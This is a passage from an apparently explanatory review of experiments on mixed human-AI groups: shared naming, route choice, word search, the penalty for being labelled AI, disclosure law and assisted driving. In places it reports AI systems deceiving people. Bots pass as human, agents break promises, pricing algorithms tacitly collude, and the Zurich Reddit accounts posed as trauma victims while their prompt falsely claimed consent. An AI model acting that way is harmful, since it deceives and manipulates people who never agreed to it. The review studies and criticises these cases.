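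| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 39% |

Agreement was higher with a few agents, lower when agents made up a third or a half of the network, and recovered when they made up three-quarters. The cooperation model had the reverse pattern, with the best results in the middle range.

Chen and colleagues explain this by who adapted to whom. They compared each person's last sentence with the agents' first-round sentences, and each agent's last sentence with the people's. In groups with three agents, the agents adapted more to the people than the people did to them, but there were too few agents for the difference to be statistically significant. In groups with eight or more agents, people adapted significantly more than agents did. In the middle range, neither side adapted enough to produce one shared description.

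Part of the pattern would arise even if nobody influenced anyone. Suppose people agree with each other and agents agree with each other, but people and agents describe the figure differently. Average agreement will then be lowest when the group has equal numbers of people and agents, because that is when the most pairs combine a person with an agent. A group of 18 agents and 6 people has 276 possible pairs, of which 153 consist of two agents and only 15 of two people. A high average in that group could mostly show that agents agree with one another.

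### Whose words and ideas prevailed

The content of the descriptions shows that people adopted the agents' way of describing things. Chen and colleagues traced the words still in use at the end back to the rounds in which they first appeared, and scored how much of their spread was due to agents rather than people. They did the same for ideas by grouping sentences with similar meanings. In the group with eight agents, the agents' score for words was 60.7 per cent.

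The score already adjusts for the number of agents and people, so 50 per cent means that both used the words equally per head. For a single word, a score of 60.7 per cent would mean that each agent used it about one and a half times as often as each person did early on. This is a clear lead, but a smaller one than the paper suggests when it presents the score as agents contributing 60.7 per cent of the final words while making up a third of the group.

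The agents' score for ideas in the same group was only about 36 per cent, judging from the ratio Chen and colleagues report. So agents supplied more than their share of the wording, while people still supplied most of the ideas. In the group with 12 agents, the score for ideas was higher than the score for words, and with 18 agents the score for ideas reached 100 per cent.

In its final descriptions, the group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a description compared the figure to something in the real world, the first group averaged 0.80 and the second 0.05. People in the second group also said they agreed less with the final description, even though the two groups had similar agreement scores. These scores don't show whether people like a description or have merely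 accepted it.

### Agents that start out alike

Agents were influential partly because their sentences were much more alike than people's before anyone had interacted, as one would expect from copies of the same model. A person who met several agents in different rounds therefore kept seeing the figure described in the same way, while each person she met described it differently. The agents also changed their sentences less over the 40 rounds. People were less willing to adopt sentences that they thought came from an AI, but more willing to adopt sentences close to what the rest of the group was writing. When most of the group are agents, the group's sentences are mainly the ones the agents began with.

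Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the behaviour of the eight agents in a group of 24. Instructing the agents to stick to their own wording reduced agreement by a further 9.6 per cent and more than doubled their influence on ideas relative to words. Instructing them to imitate their partners reduced that relative influence by 43 per cent, without significantly changing agreement.

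Replacing the agents with a weaker version of the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had the largest effect, raising agreement from 0.534 to 0.725, slightly above the all-human group. According to Chen and colleagues, the smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent from one round to the next, so people were free to agree among themselves. Agents made up a third of the group in both cases, so their number alone did not cause the sharp fall in agreement at that share. The more capable model lowered agreement more because its descriptions were more consistent.

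All of these comparisons rest on very few groups. The study had 127 human participants across eight conditions, and the number in each condition is what a single group of 24 would need. The statistical tests compare members of these groups, but people who have influenced one another for 40 rounds are not independent observations. One group may settle on a good description early and another may not, just because of who met whom. With one group per condition, these chance differences can't be distinguished from the effect of the agents. The group that agreed most also had only three agents, the group that the agents dominated had only six people, and every group described the same tangram.

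*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) shows how much luck can matter. In the study, statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease passed through grids of 25 positions. At each position, a person or an agent chose the neighbouring statement that the group would most likely accept and rewrote it. The measured spread of opinions ended at 0.45 in a network of people and at 0.20 in one with equal numbers of people and agents. Here an even mixture went with more agreement, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found.

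But Gaubert and colleagues ran each of those networks only once. They ran the agent-only version 21 times, and the uncertainty they report for its average implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between identical runs. The gap of 0.25 between the human and mixed networks is smaller, so it could easily be due to chance. If human groups vary as much, the differences between the tangram groups may also be due to chance.

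### Alike on a crowded road

Starting out alike helps agents agree, but in some situations people do better when they make different choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave commuters a daily choice between two identical roads. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of commuters on the same road, so everyone's journey took 60 minutes if they split evenly.

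Ezaki and colleagues had groups of 50 agents, all using the same GPT model, choose between two roads. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would see it and switch to that road, about 96 per cent of the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from about 95 minutes to 26 by being the only one to switch. Few did, apparently because each expected the others to switch. Agents based on two other companies' models shifted in the same direction but did not stay stuck on one road.

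The crowding came from giving similar agents the same information. Ezaki and colleagues kept the group at 20 agents and varied how many received the warning, giving the rest only the previous day's travel times. The typical journey took 71 minutes when no agent received the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all 20 did. Journeys were shortest when a minority had a reason to behave differently from the majority.

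Ezaki and colleagues also varied the number of agents directly, using groups of 20 with 5, 10 or 15 agents and people in the other places. They ran eight groups for each number, which makes this a much firmer test of the effect of the agents' share than the tangram experiment. The imbalance between the roads grew with each increase in the agents' share, and people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people, so the overall average of 71 minutes describes neither group. If those agents had been choosing routes for customers, the customers would have borne nearly all the delay.

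### Searching for a hidden word

In another experiment, a roughly equal mix of people and AI agents did better than either alone. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, had players look for a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite". A player made ten guesses and after each one saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. The next player saw only the best guess so far and its score, then made ten more guesses. Each game had ten rounds. In the mixed games, each round was randomly assigned to a person or an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, so agents played about half of the rounds. Players were not told that an AI might be involved.

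The researchers averaged the highest score in each round over 200 games. Mixed games scored 87.8, compared with 65.3 for games with only Gemini agents. Mixed games also did significantly better than games in which a different person played each round, but these human chains caught up in the last two rounds, so most of the advantage over people came from reaching high scores sooner.

People and agents searched differently. In games with only agents, 99 per cent of rounds consisted mainly of guesses close to the hint, even when the hint was poor. People stayed close when the hint scored well but tried something quite different when it scored badly. In an average agent-only game, 37 per cent of the words were new, compared with 58 per cent in mixed games. Agents scored much higher in mixed games than on their own, while people scored about the same in both. People's better starting points seem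 to have helped the agents.

Random variation did not have the same benefit. Li and colleagues made the agents' output less predictable by raising their temperature setting. The agents used somewhat more varied words but did not score better. In the colour game, by contrast, bots that occasionally moved at random helped a group out of a deadlock. A random move to one of three colours had a fair chance of being useful there, while a random word is almost certainly far from the target.

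Combining Gemini with a second model, GPT-5.1, raised the score to 72.8. This gain was about a third as large as the gain from combining Gemini with people. Some of the benefit therefore came from having different kinds of player, and an organisation could get part of it by using models from more than one supplier. But Li and colleagues tested only one proportion of people to agents, so it is unclear whether half is the best share or a few people would have been enough.

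Half the players were also agents in one of the tangram groups, where agreement fell by 14.5 per cent. A plausible explanation is that the tasks differed. In the word game, the hidden word gave every guess an objective score and each player passed on only the best one, so nobody had to persuade anyone. A strange guess could help everyone who followed, and did no harm if it failed. In the tangram game, a description was useful only if others used it too, so each new one gave the group more to disagree about.

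The same laboratory could face both kinds of task. An even mix of researchers and AI assistants may find a better way to prepare a sample sooner, provided they can measure how well each attempt works. But when they need shared names for the steps so that everyone can follow the notes, the same mix may leave them with two sets of names. The two experiments also used different models, participants and ways of communicating, so to confirm this explanation, researchers would need to give both tasks to groups with the same members and vary the share of agents in each.

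## Whether people can tell that an AI is there

The players who searched for a hidden word did not know that an AI might be involved, while the tangram players knew that agents might be taking part. What people know about an AI can change how they treat it, and so change the outcome even if the AI behaves the same way. People can be unaware of an AI in three ways.

People may notice an agent but take it for a human. Google's Duplex, a voice assistant that phones businesses to book tables and appointments, says "um" and "ah" like a person. It could effectively pass as human on such calls, according to *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019).

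In other cases, people do not know that an AI is involved. A motorist sees the price of petrol but not whether an algorithm set it. She has no false belief about the algorithm because she does not think she is dealing with anyone. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to avoid competing without communicating, and studies of petrol markets that suggest the same.

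People may also know that an AI is present without noticing its influence. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that bots in the colour game helped resolve clashes between humans elsewhere in the network, even when players knew which neighbours were bots. A player could see a bot's colour, but not how its moves affected a clash two steps away.

Duplex and the pricing algorithm are covert agents if nobody discloses them. A notice would let the employee and the motorist know that an AI is there, which the players in the colour game already knew.

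### What an AI label does

AI agents and people behave differently, so comparing how others treat them cannot isolate the effect of the label "AI". Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, avoided this problem by using only human players. The 2,234 participants played in groups of three. Each saw the other two labelled Human or AI but did not know their own label.

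Each group of three had 12 points to divide. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. A deal became final once its members had held it for ten seconds. The value of each point fell steadily from up to £0.255 to nothing over two minutes. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and one round, drawn at random, determined each player's bonus.

In groups that contained both labels, the results were:

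| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payment when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Average payment over all rounds | £0.879 | £0.725 |

AI-labelled players earned about 18 per cent less. They lost money both by being left out and by getting worse terms, and the table shows how much each contributed. The difference in terms was £0.123, and it applied in the roughly 86 per cent of rounds in which players were part of a deal, which comes to £0.106. The difference in inclusion was 4.7 percentage points, and a place in a deal was worth about £0.93 on average, which comes to £0.044. Worse terms therefore account for 71 per cent of the gap and exclusion for 29 per cent. (The two parts add up to £0.150 because this calculation gives equal weight to each round, while the last row of the table gives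 equal weight to each participant.)

Even when all three players accepted a deal, AI-labelled players received about £0.117 less than the others. In an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure, women earned less than men mainly because others left them out of deals. An organisation that checked only whether everyone was included in a deal would therefore notice much of the gender gap but miss most of the AI gap.

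The difference was already visible in the first offers of a round. Among players with one opponent labelled Human and one labelled AI, those labelled Human themselves offered the Human about 3.3 points and the AI about 2.4. Those labelled AI offered 3.2 and 2.6, but did not know that their opponents saw them as AI. The gap in offers did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. The gap in earnings was nearly twice as large in groups of two Humans and one AI as in groups of two AIs and one Human.

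Godazgar and colleagues also tested whether people would be more generous if the AI was acting for a person. They told some groups that players might be independent AI agents, and others that players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 with independent agents and £0.148 with delegates. This difference is small and may be due to chance, although the test could not quite rule out an effect large enough to matter. Someone who sends an AI to negotiate may therefore get a worse deal because of the AI label, even if the AI bargains well.

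The analysis excludes nearly a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group, mostly because they or someone in their group dropped out. The paper does not break these exclusions down by label, so uneven dropout could have affected the gap. All the participants were in the United States and could communicate only by moving on a grid.

### When the penalty disappears

The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with, or give less to, a partner they believe is a machine. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) looked for this penalty in groups of three people and one bot and found no sign of it.

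Each member received 100 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers increased the pool by half and divided it equally among the four members. Each token contributed therefore returned only 0.375 tokens to each member, which again created a social dilemma. The bot was labelled either human or AI, and it contributed all its tokens, none of them, or the group's previous average. After each round, people saw only the group's total and their own earnings.

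Contributions in the two conditions differed by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and the analysis ruled out a difference of more than 5. The bot's behaviour also made no detectable difference, even when it never contributed. People responded to how much the group had given but could not tell who had given it, so a label could hardly change how they judged any one member's behaviour.

The result is less precise than it appears. The 236 participants came from about 80 groups, and members of a group all reacted to the same totals, but the statistical model accounts for differences between individuals and not between groups. The researchers also set the 5-token limit after registering their plan. A small penalty is therefore still possible, but one as large as in the bargaining game is unlikely.

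Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label made no difference because people saw only totals. The bargaining experiment fits this explanation, since its players could see every offer. But they could also give less to the AI-labelled player alone, which was impossible with the common pool. Reducing the AI's earnings by 15 tokens meant holding back 40, which also cost each of the other two people 15. The penalty may therefore have disappeared because nobody could direct it at the AI. To test which explanation is right, researchers could show each member's contribution but still divide the pool equally, and if the penalty returned, visibility would be the cause.

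A third experiment shows that visible behaviour does not always lead to a penalty. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, and participants knew from the start whether their partners were humans or machines. The machines were language-model agents of three types. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner, selfish ones pursued only their own earnings, and fair ones balanced their own interest against the common one, slightly favouring their own.

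People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and much less with the selfish ones. Yet they rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likeable than humans, so distrust cannot explain the lower cooperation. Yasseri and colleagues describe a more likely reason: people may expect a machine to cooperate without feeling obliged to cooperate in return. People who played with fair agents also expected the most cooperation from other participants, and in general this expectation was the strongest predictor of whether someone cooperated.

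The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then didn't. Wang and colleagues found that human cooperation was highest when agents broke promises occasionally, but this comparison combines three types of agent that also differed in other ways. It does not show that broken promises helped, and it is a poor reason to design agents that break them. Even with the fair agents, people broke their own promises more often to agents than to humans.

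Visible behaviour is therefore only part of the explanation. It gives people something to respond to, and being able to single out the AI gives them a way to respond, but whether they cooperate partly depends on how the AI behaves. The three experiments also differed in other ways, so the explanation still needs to be tested within a single game.

### The cost of openness

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured how much more cooperation a bot gets by passing as human. In their experiment, 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, either a person or a bot. About half received false information about which it was. The bot used a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave some lapses and punished prolonged defection. Bots won more cooperation than people did, but lost this advantage when their partners learned they were bots.

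The bot had an advantage mostly because cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with the bot stayed steady. People cooperated about ten percentage points less when they knew their partner was a bot. This made the bot less effective than a partner known to be human, although cooperation in human pairs had fallen to about the same level by the end.

In the first round, before the partner had done anything, labelling the partner a bot had no significant effect. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made exactly the same moves. The label seems to have changed how people responded to their partner's behaviour, which supports the idea that visible conduct matters.

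The bot also adjusted its behavior. Its initial target was the payoff from mutual cooperation, and it lowered that target when it earned less, which made it less likely to try for cooperation again. The target fell further when people knew it was a bot. The initial penalty may therefore have made the bot a worse partner, which would have given people another reason not to cooperate. In an extra condition, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

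This creates a conflict between openness and efficiency. In this game, people who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so they might benefit from not knowing that their partner was a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people affected must decide whether to let bots pass as human, but a bot cannot ask for permission without revealing itself, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The paper compares this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that a musician's gender does not affect the decision.

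A jury knows about the screen and has accepted it, but people usually haven't agreed to ordinary concealment, as with the restaurant employee who answers Duplex's call. Telling people that some of their partners may be machines, without saying which ones, would be closer to the jury's situation. The 2019 experiment did not test whether the bot would keep its advantage if people were told this.

The main arguments for disclosure despite its drawbacks include consent and accountability. On consent, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt called in Nature Middle East (2019) for a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. On accountability, if a company's agent passes as an ordinary member of the public, the people it misleads have no reason to complain to the company.

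The third argument concerns trust after people discover that an AI was hidden from them. A laboratory game ends before concealment can damage later relationships, so its results include the benefits of deception but not all the harm. That harm became visible when a research team tested covert AI agents in a real community.

### The Reddit experiment

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. University of Zurich researchers secretly used dozens of accounts there to test whether AI-generated comments could change people's minds. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*), and the accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder.

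The researchers knew that the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. But some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The AI's instructions also included the false statement that users had given informed consent, according to iAfrica.

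According to a draft of the findings, the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, measured by how often a comment led someone to mark their view as changed. The forum encourages people to mark these changes publicly, and a mark does not show whether the person still held the new view a week later.

The figure also combines the effect of the writing with the effect of the lies. An AI can claim whatever personal experience suits the argument, which an honest human commenter can't do. Because no account disclosed that it was an AI, the experiment could not show how much of the effect depended on people believing they were talking to a human. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare the same arguments with and without the invented identity, and with and without disclosure.

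The moderators learned about the experiment only after it had ended, and they told the forum's members in April 2025. They objected to the deception and the lack of consent. Retraction Watch reported that they noted OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

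Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. This loss of trust also harms members who never encountered any of the accounts. Someone who writes honestly about being assaulted may now face readers who wonder whether a machine made it up.

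Godazgar and colleagues also deceived their participants by labelling humans as AI. But those participants had agreed to join an experiment, and the researchers told them the truth at the end. The members of r/changemyview had come to discuss their opinions and had no chance to refuse to take part.

The university first defended the project. Its ethics commission issued the lead researcher a formal warning, but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to their importance. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. A university spokesperson later said that the ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, though its recommendations were not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* gives this account. The researchers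 decided not to publish. The university also promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities beforehand, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

Outside experts cannot properly check the claim about persuasion because the study was not published. The experiment burdened the forum's members and gave the public only an uncertain figure.

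### How well people recognise an AI

The Zurich draft also stated that forum users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence than a test in which people have to decide, because users may keep their suspicions to themselves. In a March 2025 study that tested this more directly, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*. GPT-4.5 is no longer among the strongest models, so current systems may be mistaken for humans more often. The figure also does not show how well people would do over weeks of working with an AI, when they would have more chances to notice something odd.

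People can also mistake humans for machines. In the bargaining experiment, every opponent labelled as an AI was a person, but only 9.2 per cent of participants said they had doubted the labels. The design gave about a quarter of players no AI-labelled opponent, so the share among the rest could have been about 12 per cent. It is hard to tell from moves on a grid who made them, and most participants apparently believed the labels.

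False labels and false suspicions can do harm. The people whom others mistook for AI earned 18 per cent less. If covert agents become common, people who write or negotiate in an unusual way may suffer a similar penalty because others mistake them for AI.

An agent can gain influence without imitating a person well. *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that collected data from aNobii, a social network for book lovers, through an account with an empty profile. After the site changed its settings in 2010, users could see that the account had visited their profiles. People began writing to it, and 1,263 of them eventually left public messages. By December 2011, only a well-known writer had received messages from more people.

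The researchers then had the account send about 3,000 suggestions of people to connect with. Of the 361 users who made a new connection within 36 hours, 52 per cent followed the suggestion. That is about 190 people, or roughly 6 per cent of the suggestions, so the account did influence people, but less than it would seem from the first percentage. It had gained attention only by visiting people's pages. The account made no claim about what it was, so a rule against pretending to be human would not have prevented this.

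### Influence that people do not notice

People can know that an AI is present without knowing how it affects their choices. Suppose a researcher in the laboratory with the shared microscope is writing to her manager about whether to buy a second one, with a writing assistant that she knows is an AI. Whenever she pauses, it suggests the next few words, and most of its suggestions favour the purchase. She accepts some of them because they save time. By the end, she has written a stronger case than she intended, and reading it over may convince her.

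She can see and reject every suggestion the assistant makes, but she can't see those it might have made against the purchase. If her colleagues use the same assistant, the manager will receive several letters with similar arguments and may take them for independent opinions.

To detect this kind of influence, researchers would need to randomly assign people to assistants that lean in opposite directions, then measure their opinions once the assistant is off. Participants' reports would not be enough, because people may underestimate an influence or deny it. Researchers would still need to ask whether participants noticed the slant, to distinguish unnoticed influence from ordinary persuasion.

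In the common-pool experiment, people with an AI-labelled member in their group were somewhat less likely to say they had adjusted to what the group expected. Yet their contributions followed the group's about as closely as those of people in the other condition. The difference in survey answers was one significant result among several questions, so it may be due to chance, but it shows why researchers need to measure behaviour as well as self-reports.

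The tangram experiment is closer to the letter about the microscope, because people adopted the agents' wording even though they knew that agents might be present. But they did not know which partners were agents, so the experiment does not show whether labelling each sentence would have protected them. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that people can conform to robots and follow unethical advice from ChatGPT. Systems that people know are artificial can therefore influence them, but these findings do not show how often AI systems influence people without being noticed.

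### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes disclosure a legal duty in many cases. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect shortly before that date, delayed only one part of it, according to Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026). Generative systems already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rule on machine-readable marks. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

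The article sets out four duties. A provider is the organisation that develops a system or offers it under its own name, and a deployer is one that uses a system professionally.

| Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can identify it as artificial |
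| Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits | Tell the people exposed to them |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes or certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest | Label them as artificial |

The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI covers chatbots, voice assistants and bots on social networks. People must get this information by the time of first contact, and a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?* explains that an agent acting for someone must also identify that person or organisation. An exception applies when the system is obviously an AI, such as a coding assistant that only professional developers use. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret this exception narrowly.

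These rules address agents that people take for human. A voice assistant like Duplex would have to identify itself at the start of the call and name the customer or business it was calling for. This helps with accountability but may not prevent the machine penalty, since describing an AI as a person's delegate did not clearly reduce the penalty in the bargaining experiment. The rules are also hard to enforce. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that people who use AI for fraud or impersonation are the least likely to label it. Machine-readable marks do not depend on their honesty, but people who see the content cannot perceive the marks.

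The law does much less about AI systems that people do not know are there. The duty to disclose an interaction does not apply to systems that work only in the background or observe without engaging, according to Mondaq's *Using AI In Your Business?*. The rules on emotion recognition and deepfakes cover some systems that nobody talks to. But a petrol-pricing algorithm neither talks to motorists nor produces deepfakes, so motorists would generally learn nothing about it from the notices these rules require.

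People can also be affected by someone else's AI assistant without knowing it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that if a customer-service employee sends a reply drafted by an AI, the drafting tool does not have to disclose itself to the customer. The customer correctly thinks that a human sent the message but may not know that an AI drafted it.

Disclosure does least to reduce the influence of an AI that people already know is there. Even if the researcher writing to her manager saw a clear notice every time she opened the assistant, its suggestions could still favour the purchase. To notice the slant, she would need something to compare the suggestions with, such as arguments against the purchase or a draft she had written before turning the assistant on.

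## When AI assists people in dealing with one another

When an AI assistant makes a researcher's letter more favourable to buying a microscope, it also affects the manager who reads the letter. Helping one person changes the other's situation, and it can change what both could gain by talking, giving way or returning a favour. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which people drove toy cars towards each other.

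### Two cars on one road

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had pairs of people drive toward each other from opposite ends of a single-lane road. Each driver wanted to reach the far end quickly, but they would crash unless at least one left the road, which took time. This is the game of chicken, also called the snowdrift game.

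Let b be the benefit of driving the whole road without an obstacle, and c the time and effort lost by swerving by hand. A car with automatic steering swerves at the last moment if its driver keeps going straight, and the loss from that swerve is c*. The table shows one driver's score for the illustrative values b = 10, c = 4 and c* = 3.

| Driver's choice | Partner goes straight | Partner swerves |
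|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual steering | 0 | b = 10 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | b − c* = 7 | b = 10 |
| Swerve by hand | b − c = 6 | b − c = 6 |

With manual steering, a driver's best choice depends on what the other driver does. Swerving scores 6 either way, while going straight scores 10 if the other driver swerves and 0 if they also go straight. Two drivers who meet repeatedly can average 8 each by taking turns swerving, scoring 10 in one round and 6 in the next.

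With automatic steering on both cars, a driver does better by going straight whatever the partner does, scoring 7 instead of 6 if the partner also goes straight and 10 instead of 6 if the partner gives way. But if both go straight, each gets 7 per round, which is less than the average of 8 from taking turns. Giving way is now a favour, because the driver loses 1 point in this round and gains 3 in the next only if the partner returns it. With manual steering, giving way to a partner determined to go straight was in the driver's own interest.

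Shirado and colleagues describe the new game as a prisoner's dilemma. A single round does not quite fit the usual definition, because two drivers who both swerve get 6 each, which is less than they get if both go straight. The dilemma arises only over several rounds, when taking turns is the cooperative choice.

Whether the drivers lose anything depends on c*. Taking turns averages b − c/2, so it beats automatic steering only when c* is more than half of c (here, 2). If c* is 1, both drivers score 9 by going straight and have no reason to take turns. If c* is between 2 and 4, they face the dilemma just described. If c* is 5, a driver who expects the partner to go straight does better by swerving (6) than by going straight (5). This restores the original incentive to take turns, but it is weaker than with manual steering because a driver who fails to give way to a determined partner now loses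 1 point instead of 6.

### What the drivers did

In the experiment, 300 people in the United States drove the cars over the internet, watching the road through a camera on the car. The cars were about 6.5 centimetres long and lost 75 per cent of their speed when they left the road. Each pair played ten rounds. In every round, a bonus of $1.50 shrank to nothing over 30 seconds, and drivers who crashed got none of it.

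All the cars warned their drivers when another car was close, and one version did nothing more. A second also braked automatically, stopping once and leaving the drivers to decide who would move. A third steered automatically if the driver kept going after the warning. The fourth both braked and steered, and its automatic swerve was so slow that it left the driver worse off than swerving by hand (c* greater than c). Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", while their cars faced each other. Both drivers in a pair always had the same equipment and knew it. There were 15 pairs for each of the eight combinations, so each figure below is a share of 150 rounds.

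| Rounds in which drivers were taking turns | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, turn-taking was rare even among manual drivers, so automatic steering could not reduce it much. The evidence is stronger in the column with messages, where turn-taking fell from about a quarter of rounds to none with automatic steering. The percentages are rough, because each comes from only 15 pairs and a pair's ten rounds are not independent, but none of the 30 pairs with automatic steering ever took turns.

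Automatic braking made people more willing to give way, while automatic steering made them less willing. In pairs without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 48.6 per cent of rounds with automatic braking, compared with 34.6 per cent for manual driving. The braking slowed the cars and gave each driver time to see what the other would do. People with automatic steering drove faster towards each other, and one driver gave way in only 4.7 per cent of rounds. Even a driver who swerved early often did so too late for the partner to benefit.

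Faster driving also left less time to communicate. Manual drivers who could send messages did so 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.3 per cent for those with automatic steering. Many of these messages came too late, after the cars had passed each other.

The paper also reports that purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6 to 79.3 per cent with automatic steering. The measure gave drivers no credit for a swerve that the car made, so it mostly counted how often people relied on the steering, and the rise does not necessarily mean that their motives changed. Without messages, drivers left the swerve to the car 88.3 per cent of the time and counted as purely self-interested 88.0 per cent of the time. With messages, the two figures were 71.0 and 70.7 per cent.

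The cars with both systems are a better test of whether payoffs explain the result. The incentive to take turns had returned, and drivers without messages gave way about as often as those with braking alone. But messages did not increase turn-taking. Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic steering also stopped people from seeing the other car as a problem they shared. The payoffs could explain this more simply, because these drivers lost much less by failing to agree than they would have in a crash. They also used the messages only 17.7 per cent of the time. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

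### What the drivers gained and lost

Automatic steering significantly reduced crashes, although drivers could still hit each other from the side when returning to the road. People also reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average than with manual driving, which was worth $0.125 per round. Automatic braking made people more considerate, but it delayed their arrival and did not significantly reduce crashes.

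Drivers with automatic steering even earned more than the pairs who successfully took turns. So the experiment was closer to the example in which c* is 1 than to the one in which it is 3, and people lost no money when turn-taking disappeared. Drivers with automatic steering may have earned more partly because manual drivers spend time working out who will give way, which the simple payoffs leave out.

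People with automatic steering were also no less satisfied with their partners or their cars. In general, participants were more satisfied with a partner who gave way to them and less satisfied after a crash. Manual drivers with messages averaged $0.558 per round, while drivers with automatic steering averaged $0.654. Shirado and colleagues calculate from this that the manual drivers gave up 14.7 per cent of possible earnings for the opportunity to reciprocate. But the researchers assigned the cars at random, so no driver could decide whether that opportunity was worth the lost earnings.

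In 30 further pairs, all able to exchange messages, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off after the fifth round. Drivers who gained it soon gave way less often. The strongest reason for concern is that drivers who lost it did not significantly change how often they gave way, how they drove or how much they communicated, although they could now crash head-on.

This suggests that people adopt the habits of assisted driving faster than they drop them. The evidence is limited, however, because only 15 pairs lost the steering assistance and they had just five rounds to adjust. The analysis also compared them with pairs who kept the assistance. Comparing them with pairs driving manually for the first time would show more directly whether the earlier assistance had hindered them.

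*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, with 120 pairs, that compared the toy cars with similar cars in a virtual world. Nobody with automatic steering took turns in either setting. Among manual drivers, messages increased turn-taking from 4.7 to 24.7 per cent with physical cars, but only from 15.3 to 17.3 per cent with virtual ones. The setting therefore affects how well people coordinate without automatic steering, a reason for caution about studies that use only simulators. The experiment was not an independent replication, since largely the same team ran it and some of its figures for physical cars match those from 2023.

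### When an agent speaks for someone

In *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf*, Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara (2025) tested an agent that could take over one side of a voice call. Eighteen pairs each had three five-minute calls, in which one person asked the other about fictional students while secretly doing sums. In one call, the questioner had no help. In another, the agent did all the questioner's talking and the questioner could not hear the call. In the third, the questioner could listen and speak at any time, and the agent spoke when the questioner didn't. The agent spoke by playing clips of the questioner's voice from an earlier practice session, and a language model chose which clip to use.

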